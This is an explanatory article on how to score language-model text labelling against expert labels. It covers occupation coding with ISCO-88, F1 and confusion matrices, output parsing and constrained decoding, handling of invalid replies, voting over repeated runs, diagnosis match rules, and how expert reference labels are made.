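# Scoring Language Model Outputs against Expert Labels: Top-k Precision, Human Agreement Targets and Types of Error

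## What it means to score a model against expert labels

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can sort texts into categories. A researcher supplies a text and a list of defined categories, and the model returns those that fit. Political scientists use this method on news reports about political violence, labour-market researchers on job postings, and the MIT AI Incident Tracker on reports of AI incidents. To check how well the model sorts, subject experts label a sample of the same texts by hand, and a program compares their labels with the model's.

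*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) is a small example of the whole procedure. The study used a model to sort conversations from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan into work, coursework and personal use. One of the study's authors read about 50 conversations per country and labelled them from the same definitions, without seeing the model's answers. The researchers dropped the ambiguous conversations, which left 194 to compare. Even if they dropped only a few, the comparison doesn't show how the model handles ambiguous conversations, which it also has to label.

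People use models to label text when there is too much of it to read. According to *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation* (2025), a linguistics method paper, a statistically adequate sample for a collection of 50,000 to 150,000 lines is typically 1–3% of it, and nobody reads the rest. The model's wrong labels look as tidy as its right ones, so the expert-labelled sample is the main evidence of quality. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) replicated 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies and found that wrong labels can hide a real effect, produce a false one or reverse its direction in a later statistical analysis. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, but any model that makes mistakes can cause these problems. The paper's literature review also found that 48 of the 85 papers recommending models for such work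 disregarded validation.

### Coding 36,062 jobs

Epidemiologists who study illness caused by work ask people what jobs they have held and get short free-text answers. An expert coder turns each answer into a standard occupation code. The researchers then look up the code in a job exposure matrix, a table that estimates how likely each occupation is to involve hazards such as welding fumes or silica dust, and how strong the exposure is. An experienced coder can code only roughly 2,700 jobs a month by hand. *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues, 2026) describes OPERAG, a system that assigns the codes with a language model, and scores it against expert codes.

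The test data come from AsiaLymph, a hospital-based study of lymphoma among Chinese populations in East Asia. Each job has four text fields (title, tasks, employer, and the employer's main product or service), and the median job has ten words in total. One job has the title "Farming", the tasks "Planting" and the employer "Going up to the mountains and down to the countryside", which is the name of the Mao-era campaign that sent young people from the cities to work on the land. The expert coders could not assign a code to 117 of the 36,179 jobs, which left 36,062 with a code to compare against.

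The codes come from a taxonomy, meaning a fixed set of categories, often a tree in which broad categories contain narrower ones. This one is the International Labour Organization's *International Standard Classification of Occupations 88 (ISCO-88)* (1988), which a newer version, ISCO-08, has since replaced. Elias and Birch (1994), in *ISCO 88 (COM)*, a guide to the European Union's variant, explain the numbering. One digit stands for a major group, two digits for a sub-major group, three for a minor group and four for a unit group, so each extra digit moves one step down the tree. Here are two codes taken apart, with the group titles from Statistics Maldives' *International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO-88)*:

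| Level | Number of groups | Code 3433 | Code 4121 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Major group | 10 | 3: Technicians and associate professionals | 4: Clerks |
| Sub-major group | 28 | 34: Other associate professionals | 41: Office clerks |
| Minor group | 116 | 343: Administrative associate professionals | 412: Numerical clerks |
| Unit group | 390 | 3433: Bookkeepers | 4121: Accounting and bookkeeping clerks |

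Each digit of an ISCO-88 code places a job in a narrower group, so arithmetic on the codes is meaningless. A model that answers 3439 for a bookkeeper gets the first three digits right. A model that answers 4121 gets none right, even though that job involves very similar tasks, because ISCO-88 puts major group 3 one skill level above clerks. A researcher can therefore score the same answer separately on its first digit, its first two, its first three and all four.

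When a job description is too vague for a unit group, the coder uses a broader group and fills the remaining digits with zeros. For example, 6110 means minor group 611, market gardeners and crop growers, with the crop unknown. But 1210, directors and chief executives, is a real unit group, the only one in minor group 121. A program therefore needs the full list of codes to determine whether a final zero means the coder stopped early. This matters when separating answers that are too broad or too specific from answers that are wrong.

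Other taxonomies nest their codes in the same way, with different punctuation. O\*NET-SOC is an American classification with 1,016 specific occupations. *A Multi-Stage Framework with Taxonomy-Guided Reasoning for Occupation Classification* (Achananuparp and Lim, 2025) gives the example of the O\*NET-SOC code for data scientists, 15-2051.00, which falls under 15-2051, then 15-205, then 15-2, then 15.

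Besides a list of titles, coders need a codebook that defines each category and gives rules for when it applies. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes a typical entry as a definition, criteria for inclusion and exclusion, and examples. The ISCO-88 index entry for 6111, field crop and vegetable growers, follows this pattern. It defines the work, lists the tasks, names some occupations that belong (rice farmer, cotton farmer) and gives the codes of some that belong elsewhere, such as farm labourer (9211). Even so, the person who wrote "Farming" and "Planting" could plausibly go under 6111, 9211 or the vaguer 6110.

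A reference label is the expert label against which the researcher scores the model's answer. In AsiaLymph, two study centres independently coded each job from the original Chinese, using Taiwan's national classification. Experts translated the descriptions into English and converted the codes to ISCO-88, and a third expert coder resolved disagreements and ambiguous conversions. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, use the common names "gold-standard" and "ground-truth" labels, and warn that even carefully made ones may contain errors. When the model and the expert disagree, either may be wrong. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, add that the text and the coding rule may allow more than one defensible reading. Langezaal and colleagues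 acknowledge that no job description outside the examples printed in the index has one objectively correct code. Like nearly everyone, they still treat the expert code as the gold standard, so their scores measure agreement with the particular experts who assigned the codes.

OPERAG handles each job in three steps:

- **Retrieve 30.** Software converts the job description, and each of 523 entries from the ISCO-88 index, into a long list of numbers called an embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then fetches the 30 entries closest to the job.
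- **Rank five.** A language model receives those 30 entries with the job description and returns the five likeliest codes in order.
- **Pick one.** The same model gets a new prompt containing only the five entries, and chooses a code.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so OPERAG runs the ranking and the picking five times and keeps the most frequent code. If there is a tie, it prompts again until one code has a majority. The language model is Qwen3-14B, in a compressed version small enough for an ordinary workstation. Langezaal and colleagues chose it because job histories are patient data, which often cannot leave the institution that holds them. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of what the largest models could do. OPERAG does not learn from expert-coded jobs, so the AsiaLymph codes can be used purely for testing. It also produces a ranked shortlist before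 its final code, so a researcher can score both the ranking and the pick.

With 36,062 jobs to score, a program has to be able to read the model's answers. Fang and colleagues give the example of a model that must score a text from 0 to 2 but replies "two" or puts the number in a sentence. Structured output solves this by restricting the model to a fixed format, in this case a single integer. OPERAG's format is one code followed by a short justification.

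### One category, several categories, or a point on a scale

Occupation coding is a single-label task: each job gets exactly one code, and the answer either matches or does not. (It can match at one level of the tree and fail at the next, but at any given level the result is yes or no.)

Other tasks are multi-label, meaning that one text can call for several labels. Achananuparp and Lim apply their method to one such task, labeling skills, as well as to occupations. Suppose the expert lists three skills for a job posting and the model lists four, two of which are on the expert's list. Marking that answer right or wrong loses most of the information, so it is better to report that two of the model's four skills were correct and that it found two of the expert's three.

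Categories can also have an order. Fang and colleagues use a rubric that rates how specific a student's study goal is, from 0 for no detail to 1 for partly specific and 2 for fully specific. If the expert gives 0, answering 2 is a worse mistake than answering 1, but a plain count of matches treats them alike. They recommend measures that penalise an answer more the further it is from the expert's. Occupation codes have no such order, although they look like numbers.

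### Counting matches and mistakes

For single-label tasks the basic tool is the confusion matrix, a table with the reference labels in rows and the model's answers in columns. Each cell holds the number of items with that combination. Suppose an expert and a model have both sorted the same 100 job descriptions into three ISCO-88 codes (the counts are invented):

| Expert's code | Model: 3433 | Model: 4121 | Model: 2411 | Total |
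| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3433 Bookkeepers | 12 | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| 4121 Accounting and bookkeeping clerks | 3 | 54 | 3 | 60 |
| 2411 Accountants | 0 | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 15 | 64 | 21 | 100 |

The matches lie on the diagonal. Accuracy is their share of all items: (12 + 54 + 16) / 100, or 82%.

Precision and recall are calculated for one category at a time. Precision is the share of the model's answers in a category that are correct, or the diagonal cell divided by its column total. The model answered "bookkeeper" 15 times and was right 12 times, so its precision was 0.80. Recall is the share of the category's true members that the model found, or the diagonal cell divided by its row total. The expert marked 20 bookkeepers and the model found 12 of them, so its recall was 0.60. Since only the divisor differs, precision exceeds recall whenever the model uses a category less often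 than the expert does. This is why Tai and Li use the gap between the two as a warning sign.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 for bookkeepers is 0.69. F1 is a harmonic mean, so it stays close to the lower of precision and recall. An ordinary average could give a poor model a much higher score. For example, a model that answered "bookkeeper" once in 100 jobs, correctly, would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.05. Their ordinary average is 0.53, while F1 is about 0.10.

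In the table, F1 is 0.87 for clerks and 0.78 for accountants. The plain average over the three categories, called macro-F1, is 0.78, a little under the accuracy. The gap can be much larger. A program that ignored the text and answered 4121 every time would have an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of 0.25, because its F1 is zero for the other two categories. Real data can be just as unbalanced. In a collection of statements about European summits that Tai and Li use, 60.5% fall in a single category called "Descriptive".

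In AsiaLymph the largest category has 2,251 jobs, the median category has 26 and the smallest has one. Langezaal and colleagues report macro-F1 alongside accuracy because large categories dominate accuracy. But macro-F1 gives the category with one job as much weight as the category with 2,251, even though the smallest category's score depends heavily on how the model handled that one job.

Unlike either figure, the matrix shows which categories the model mixes up. In the invented table, the model's most common error is labeling bookkeepers as clerks, which it did six times. A researcher would start by reading those six descriptions, because the counts don't show whether the error comes from the model, the expert or the codebook. With the 389 codes in AsiaLymph, a full matrix would have more than 150,000 cells, nearly all of them empty. Langezaal and colleagues instead take the three most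 common codes in each major group and list the wrong codes that OPERAG gave most often in their place.

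## Turning a model's answer into a label that can be scored

A confusion matrix has a column for every category, and some replies fit none of them. A model asked for an ISCO-88 code may answer "3433 or 4121", give a number that isn't in the classification, or write that the job description is too vague. The researcher has to decide how to handle such replies before computing any score. Papers often describe these decisions only in an appendix, though they can change a result by several points.

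### Reading the reply

An output schema specifies the fields of an answer, such as OPERAG's code and justification, and the values each field may hold. Researchers often ask the model for JSON, a text notation that gives each field a name. A program called a parser then extracts the label from the reply.

Parsers can be strict or lenient. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark in which models label mathematical code "aligned" or "misaligned", uses a strict one. When the prompt asks for a single word, the reply must contain only the label, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces, so "I think it's aligned" is a failure. The parser in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), which tests how well models simulate people's survey answers, takes the first standalone capital letter that matches an answer option. It reads "My answer is C" correctly, but it would record "A careful reader would choose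 C" as A. A strict parser rejects some good answers, but the researcher can count the rejections, while a lenient parser's mistakes look like any other label.

Some models produce far more unreadable replies than others. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), several small models each sorted about 65,000 software packages. Even with a parser that allowed for common slips such as a missing bracket, the smallest model gave 72 invalid replies and the largest gave 1,137, or 1.7%. One remedy is to ask again at a slightly higher temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random, since at a low temperature the same prompt tends to produce the same broken reply. Retrying is fair as long as only format errors trigger it, because retrying wrong answers would give the model extra guesses.

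Constrained decoding prevents malformed replies. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Constrained decoding sets the probabilities of forbidden tokens to zero and scales up the rest so that they add to 1. Suppose a model writes each ISCO-88 code as one token, and gives the correct code a probability of 0.5, the other valid codes a total of 0.3 and nonexistent codes a total of 0.2. Removing the nonexistent codes raises the probability of the correct one to 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.625.

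Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove the general case. Let Z₁ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at the first step of the correct answer, Z₂ at the second step, and so on up to the last step, T. Then

P(correct, constrained) = P(correct) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Z is never greater than 1, so the constraint can't lower the chance of a correct answer if the prompt and the preceding reasoning stay the same. The proof also assumes that the constraint permits the correct answer, but it is easy to exclude one by mistake. For example, allowing only the 390 unit groups of ISCO-88 would rule out 6110, the code experts use for a grower whose crop is unknown, so the model would get every such job wrong.

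Earlier studies had found that strict formats make models reason worse. Nguyen and colleagues tested open models on mathematics problems and letter puzzles, and traced most of that loss to differences in the prompts and the requested formats. When both were the same, constrained decoding matched or beat free output. Limiting the values an answer could take (to exactly four letters, for instance) gave more consistent gains, of up to 17.4%, than fixing only its format. A list of permitted codes is the same kind of constraint, though their main tasks didn't involve sorting texts.

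A reply can fit the schema and still be wrong. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five small models on 14 structured-output tasks. Between 78.6% and 92.9% of replies fit the schema without constrained decoding, and 100% did with it, but content errors remained.

### Invented categories and surplus ones

If the model's output is not restricted to labels in the taxonomy, the program has to check that each label is there. Kamen (2025), in *Order from Chaos*, measured how often that check fails. Kamen gave ten models the same prompt and the same 8,660 texts from news collections, then compared their answers with the categories that experts had chosen. The taxonomy was the Interactive Advertising Bureau's list of 690 content categories, which online advertisers use. The prompt allowed only categories from the list, or "None" if nothing fit.

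Kamen defines two measures for each text:

- hallucination ratio = categories that aren't in the taxonomy / all categories the model gave
- category inflation ratio = categories the model gave / categories the experts gave

Suppose the experts assign four categories and the model returns six, of which three match the experts' and one doesn't exist. The hallucination ratio is 1/6, or 17%, and the inflation ratio is 6/4, or 1.5. Precision is 3/6 and recall is 3/4. An inflation ratio of 1 means only that the model returned as many categories as the experts assigned, and all of them could still be wrong.

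The experts assigned 4.01 categories per text on average, and every model assigned more. Here are five of the ten:

| Model | Categories per text | Invented | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5.02 | 2.2% | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| GPT-120B | 5.36 | 0.7% | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6.32 | 1.1% | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 7.08 | 5.4% | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
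| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 10.51 | 5.9% | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.51 |

Invented categories were the smaller problem. A program can delete them automatically, and doing so typically removed less than half a category per text. Most of the surplus categories were real ones that the experts hadn't chosen, which a lookup can't catch. F1 hides much of this surplus, which would matter to an advertiser who had to act on every label. LLaMA 3.3 70B gave almost twice as many categories as GPT-120B, but its F1 was only 0.02 lower because the extra categories raised its recall.

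These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures don't describe current ones. Some of the paper's other numbers should be read with care. The "843%" Kamen gives for hallucination is the highest model's rate divided by the lowest's (5.9 / 0.7). Kamen's formula for accuracy divides the matches by the matches plus both kinds of error, so accuracy can never exceed precision, yet the reported accuracy exceeds precision for all ten models. The abstract gives an average recall of 45%, while the ten models' results average 73%. The counts of categories per text are more reliable because they don't depend on those formulas.

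### Dropping unreadable replies or counting them wrong

Suppose a model codes 100 jobs, gets 72 right and 18 wrong, and returns 10 replies that the parser can't read. Its accuracy is 72% if researchers count those 10 as wrong and 80% if they drop them.

Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis*, gave GPT-4o the same 4,917 patient descriptions in ten languages and scored only the cases where it returned a diagnosis. It got 978 first answers right in both English and Turkish, but it returned no diagnosis for 1 English case and 108 Turkish cases, so its score is 19.9% in English and 20.3% in Turkish. In Japanese it returned no diagnosis for 247 cases and its score is 16.9%, which would fall to 16.1% if those cases counted as wrong.

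Dropping invalid replies does the most harm when models produce them at different rates, because the models are then scored on different items. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* discarded every package that drew an invalid reply from any model, which left all the models with the same items. But the discarded packages may be harder than average, which would make the remaining test easier than the original.

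Some papers use both methods. *LeanReviewBench* leaves failures out of precision, recall and F1 but keeps them in the denominator of accuracy, so its F1 and accuracy can cover different sets of items. *When Synthetic Users Fail* leaves them out of its main scores but also reports results with them counted as wrong, so readers can see how much the choice matters. If a paper reports only one number, counting failures as wrong is the safer choice, because someone who needed a label didn't get one.

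An answer of "none of these" differs from an unreadable reply because it can be correct. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) tests models on multiple-choice questions with no valid option, where the right response is to abstain.

A test set needs items with no correct code to measure whether a model answers "none" when it should. The AsiaLymph comparison leaves out the 117 jobs that the experts couldn't code. Every remaining job has a code, so answering "none" could only lower a model's score, and the score doesn't show whether OPERAG would assign a code to a description that can't be coded.

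### Repeated runs

Self-consistency is how often a model gives the same answer when a researcher asks the same question again. Measuring it doesn't require expert labels. Majority voting, which OPERAG uses, keeps the most frequent answer from several runs.

Voting needs a rule for ties. OPERAG prompts again when votes tie, while *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), which pools the votes of eleven models, takes the tied label that comes first alphabetically. With occupation codes, that rule would favour lower numbers, so every tie between 3433 (bookkeepers) and 4121 would go to 3433. Choosing at random avoids this bias, but others can reproduce the result only if the researcher saves the random seed.

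Taking a majority vote over repeated runs often improves accuracy only slightly. In *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026), a model gave identical answers in all five runs on 99.0% of 200 test items. Majority voting reached an F1 of 0.974, compared with 0.969 for a single run, but took five times as many runs.

Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, explain why more runs add so little. Seven models judged 250 answers to reasoning questions as correct or incorrect, ten times each under three prompts. If ρ is the correlation between two runs on the same item, then N runs carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

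N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

A model that misjudges an item mostly misjudges it the same way each time. On the balanced part of the test, where half the answers were correct, the correlation between runs (ρ) was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten runs gave as much information as between 1.81 and 1.07 independent runs. Even with ρ at 0.50, a thousand runs would give less information than two independent ones.

Voting can also make labels less accurate. It gives the right label only if the model is right more than half the time on each kind of item. With one of the prompts, the smallest model accepted 78.6% of the incorrect answers. A majority vote of three independent runs would have accepted 88% of them. Real runs are correlated, so the increase would be smaller, but voting would still accept more incorrect answers than a single run.

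Consistency also depends partly on the settings. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, found that temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the model. The scores were repeatable but still inaccurate, and the direction of the error differed by model.

Labels can also vary with the wording of the prompt, which rerunning one prompt can't reveal. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) ran 20 prompts with the same meaning at temperature 0. On a task that sorts questions into six types, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 0.546 to 0.808 depending on the prompt. Voting across ten prompts made its labels much more stable and raised accuracy by about nine percent. On a second task, rating the truth of political statements, the model was stable across wordings but chose the exact category only about 30% of the time. Voting can't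 correct this pattern, which Liu calls "stubborn consistency".

High consistency may even be a warning sign. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measures a slightly different kind of consistency, whether a model applies a concept the same way across related prompts. In its medical case study, the more consistent models were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after the analysis controlled for benchmark scores.

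### Match rules for free text

A program can compare two occupation codes directly, but diagnoses usually come as free text, so the researcher needs a match rule for when two wordings count as the same answer.

Exact string matching marks "CAD" wrong when the reference label is "coronary artery disease", an example from *EarlyDx* (2026), a benchmark of emergency-department diagnoses. A synonym list fixes this for the names it includes. Experts can judge answers in any wording, but they disagree about what is close enough. In an earlier study of difficult published cases, two scorers agreed on only 66% of 80 cases.

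*EarlyDx* uses a second model to count how many of the predicted diagnoses match a reference diagnosis. A different judge model gave the same count in 89.7% of 6,975 cases, and a manual review of 100 cases agreed with the count in 94. Both checks compare only totals, so two judges that matched different pairs of diagnoses could still appear to agree.

Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, wanted a rule with no human judgement in it. They turned 5,213 published cases of genetic disease into prompts and asked seven models for a ranked list of diagnoses. Their program then scored each item on the list in two steps:

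1. It looked for the name among the labels and synonyms in Mondo, a standard taxonomy of diseases. If it found none, it took the closest Mondo entry above a similarity threshold.
2. It marked the item correct if that entry was the patient's diagnosis, an equivalent entry, or a broader disease closely above the diagnosis in the tree.

Under the second step, "geleophysic dysplasia" counts as correct for a patient with geleophysic dysplasia 2. Reese and colleagues chose this rule because the prompts contained no genetic data, so the model had no direct way to tell the subtypes apart. The best model, o1-preview from 2024, put the correct diagnosis first in 23.6% of cases, in its top three in 31.2% and in its top ten in 36.8%. Exomiser, an older diagnostic program scored the same way, reached 35.5%, 46.3% and 58.5%. The first step slightly favours Exomiser, which returns disease codes and needs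 no Mondo lookup. The lookup found no entry for 6% of the models' diagnoses, so those couldn't count as correct.

*Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) also accepts synonyms, but its rubric marks "uveitis" wrong when the reference is "sarcoid panuveitis" because the answer is too broad. Reese and colleagues' rule would accept "uveitis" if Mondo placed sarcoid panuveitis closely under it.

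The choice of matching rule can greatly change a model's score. *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, 2025) scored the same diagnoses under an exact and an approximate rule. The approximate rule also accepts other diseases that a doctor could reasonably have considered, so it measures plausibility more than correctness. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had the full case notes, its first diagnosis counted as correct in 69% of cases under the exact rule and 93% under the approximate one. When it had to gather the information by questioning a simulated patient and ordering tests, the figures were 35% and 75%.

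The match rule can also change which model comes out ahead. *MedReaMM* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scored ranked diagnoses for 625 cases in two ways. One converted each diagnosis to a code in ICD-11, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, and required the codes to match. The other required an embedding similarity of at least 0.85. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o were nearly tied on first diagnoses by code, at 41.6% and 41.3%, but GPT-4o led by 35.4% to 30.4% by similarity.

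## How the expert labels are made

Even a perfect match rule only compares the model's answer with a label that a person chose. Davis, Durieux and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a benchmarking dataset for symptom detection using large language models*, labelled the symptoms mentioned in simulated interviews between doctors and patients. Their procedure covers the usual steps:

1. They took 272 public transcripts and split them into short excerpts.
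2. They drafted a codebook of 12 symptoms that patients at their cancer centre already report in questionnaires, with definitions from a standard medical list of adverse events.
3. They tried the codebook on six conversations, discussed what went wrong, and added four symptoms and an "Other" category. They then left those six conversations out of the final set.
4. Two coders labelled each excerpt separately, in small batches to limit fatigue.
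5. They calculated how far the two coders agreed.
6. A third coder settled the disagreements, and took uncertain cases to the wider team.

The labelled set contained 3,085 excerpts. Kappa, a score on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement, averaged 0.91 for specific symptoms. It was much lower for two of the three rarest symptoms, at 0.56 for concentration problems and 0.55 for trouble drinking fluids.

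Researchers can do each of these steps differently, and some of these choices change the same model's score by ten points or more.

### Random and balanced samples

A random sample has roughly the same mix of categories as the whole collection, so accuracy on the sample estimates accuracy on the collection. But it contains few examples of rare categories. Davis and colleagues found pain in 983 excerpts and concentration problems in six. At that rate, they would have needed about 51,000 excerpts to get 100 mentions of concentration problems. Nakamura and colleagues drew 100 random texts from each of 14 political science studies, and in four of those studies fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. If a sample has only ten positive texts, changing the answer on one of them changes recall by ten percentage points.

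A balanced sample includes equal numbers from each category, or at least a minimum number from each. Researchers don't know the expert labels until the experts have finished, so they often use the model's own first answers to balance the sample. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, had a model label about 1,300 papers on tests for AI agents. They then picked 54 so that each category had at least two papers (two that measured cost and two that didn't, for example), and labelled those by hand.

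Balancing changes the score, and the direction depends on how the researcher does it. Take the invented table of 100 job descriptions, in which the expert marked 20 bookkeepers, 60 clerks and 20 accountants. Here are the scores for the same model under three kinds of sampling:

| Sample | Accuracy | Precision, bookkeepers | Recall, bookkeepers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 82% | 0.80 | 0.60 |
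| Equal numbers of each expert code | 77% | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Equal numbers of each model code | 80% | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Balancing the sample on the expert's codes doesn't change recall but raises precision, because the sample then has fewer clerks for the model to miscode as bookkeepers. Balancing on the model's codes leaves precision unchanged and raises recall from 0.60 to 0.81, because most of the bookkeepers that the model missed are among the 64 jobs it coded as clerks, and the balanced sample includes only a fraction of those jobs.

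The researcher can correct for balanced sampling by weighting the jobs. If the sample has 15 jobs from each model code and the model coded 64 jobs as "clerk", each sampled "clerk" job should count about 4.3 times (64 / 15). Unweighted scores are fine for comparing models on the same items, but they don't estimate accuracy on the full collection.

The AsiaLymph jobs show the effect with real data. OPERAG's accuracy on the natural mix is 42.6%. Langezaal and colleagues also report its accuracy for each of the ten major groups. The plain average of those ten figures is 45.7%, which is the accuracy a sample balanced across major groups would give. The whole difference comes from the armed forces, which make up 2.1% of the jobs and which OPERAG codes correctly 84.4% of the time. Without them, both figures are between 41% and 42%.

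### Choosing the experts

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a model can replace human annotators, and warns that the test can be misused because a model can pass when it is compared with weak annotators. High disagreement among the humans may come from poor training, the wrong choice of annotators, unclear guidelines or a subjective task, and the agreement score alone doesn't distinguish these causes.

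For *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians through a freelancing site to judge answers to patients' questions. They chose the physicians by their credentials and recent jobs, and ran two pilot studies in which anyone who disagreed strongly with the others had to explain why. They drew 100 questions at random, each with three answers, and three physicians rated every answer. They shuffled the order of the questions so that tiredness wouldn't always affect the same ones. Rating a whole answer took four minutes on average, so three ratings for each of the 300 answers would take about 60 hours, or $1,500 at the $25 an hour they paid. That is cheap for medical expertise, but the cost grows with every item and rater, which is one reason reference sets tend to be small.

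It isn't always clear how much expertise a task needs. The three coders in Nakamura and colleagues' study were political science PhD students, not specialists in all 14 topics. For some texts, the researchers obtained labels from specialists or from the original studies, and found no systematic evidence that these differed from the students' labels more than the students' labels differed from each other. Crowd workers given the same codebooks agreed with the students much less often. Careful reading may matter more than specialist knowledge when the codebook defines the category, but these were yes-or-no questions about political texts, and a task like medical diagnosis could be different.

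### Writing and piloting the codebook

Better rules can raise agreement more than better raters can. One of Nakamura and colleagues' tasks was to mark texts that discuss an adversary's domestic politics. The three students first used a codebook that the researchers had compiled from the published article with a model's help. Their agreement was about 0.27 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted much like kappa. The researchers then wrote clearer definitions, more explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement on the same texts rose to 0.64.

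Some of that gain could come from practice, because the students had seen the texts before. But most of the recent models, which have no memory of an earlier round, also agreed better with the students under the new rules, so the rules probably account for much of the gain. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

Items used for piloting shouldn't count towards the score, which is partly why Davis and colleagues left out their six pilot conversations. The same applies to items used to revise the prompt. Rystrøm and colleagues revised their definitions over three rounds, then revised the model's prompt until its output matched the experts' labels well enough. Agreement measured on those same labels would overstate how well the prompt does on the other 1,250 or so papers.

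Villafuerte-Gálvez, Noriega and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *The Patients’ Voice in Clostridioides difficile Infection* by tuning their prompt on 60 invented patient testimonials and then using it unchanged on the real ones.

### Labelling separately and settling disagreements

Experts label separately so that agreement between them is evidence that the labelling rules work. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users contradict them, one expert labelled 320 responses, and a second labelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels or the model's. This overlap is enough to estimate agreement, but the other 220 responses have only one expert's label, so any mistakes there stay in the reference set.

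Researchers have to measure agreement before the experts discuss their differences, because afterwards the experts agree on every label. The experts may have many differences to discuss, as in the study by Villafuerte-Gálvez and colleagues. They used two models to code 189 accounts of a serious gut infection, written by patients and relatives. Coding an account meant noting which themes were present, picking the main one and assigning a type of story. Two senior medical residents coded 16 accounts without seeing each other's labels or the models'. The team had chosen these accounts to include difficult cases.

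A calibration session then revealed substantial disagreement. Afterwards, each resident independently recoded seven of the 189 accounts, and these seven became the reference set. Each account gets between 23 and 27 codes, and the residents still disagreed on 28 codes in total, about one in six. The lead investigator alone settled these disagreements.

The residents chose the same type of story for 11 of the 16 accounts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two models, matched each resident on only six or seven, so the researchers treated the story types as exploratory. They trusted the themes more because the residents gave the same yes-or-no answer about 88% to 89% of the time. But 13 of the themes came from expressions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had picked out of the accounts and the lead investigator had grouped, so hiding the model's answers from the experts would not remove its influence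 on the labels.

There are three common ways to settle a disagreement:

- **Discussion.** The experts talk until they agree. This catches slips, because someone who overlooked a line in the text can simply correct the label.
- **A third expert.** AsiaLymph and Davis and colleagues both used one.
- **A majority vote.** Three or more people label every item, and the commonest label wins.

If a third expert labels only the disputed items, without seeing the first two labels, the result is the same as a majority vote of three, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. It also takes fewer labels: if the first two experts differ on 10% of 3,000 items, the total is 6,300, compared with 9,000 for a full vote. Neither method settles an item on which all three experts choose different categories.

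A majority vote among experts, like one among repeated runs of a model, corrects only independent errors. If three experts each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and err independently, their majority answer is correct 89.6% of the time. The vote does not help when the codebook misleads all three in the same way.

Nakamura and colleagues didn't let their coders discuss hard cases, because the coders could have developed shared interpretations that weren't in the codebook, which was all the models had. They accept that trained coders would probably have agreed more. The alternative is to let experts discuss hard cases, write every decision into the codebook, and give the model the final version. Davis and colleagues deliberately used a simple prompt, and when they reviewed errors, they attributed many of one model's false alarms about coughs to missing guidance on cases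 such as coughing up blood.

### Showing the experts the model's answer

Researchers sometimes show experts the model's labels to correct, because this seems easier than labeling from scratch. This risks anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

*Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compares labels that humans made from scratch with labels they made after seeing GPT-4o's. In this competition, 45 systems wrote answers with citations, and human judges decided whether each cited passage gave full, partial or no support to its sentence. GPT-4o judged the same sentence-passage pairs. On 22 topics, the humans worked from scratch, and GPT-4o matched them on 56% of 6,742 pairs. On another 14 topics, the humans saw GPT-4o's label and could change it, and the match rose to 72% of 4,165 pairs.

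The topics were different, so some of the gap could come from easier material, but the pattern of disagreements looks like anchoring. Cases where GPT-4o chose "partial" and the human chose "none" fell from 15.1% of pairs to 8.5%. Cases where GPT-4o chose "full" and the human chose "none" didn't fall (5.9% and 6.3%). People seem to let a debatable label stand but still correct one that is plainly wrong.

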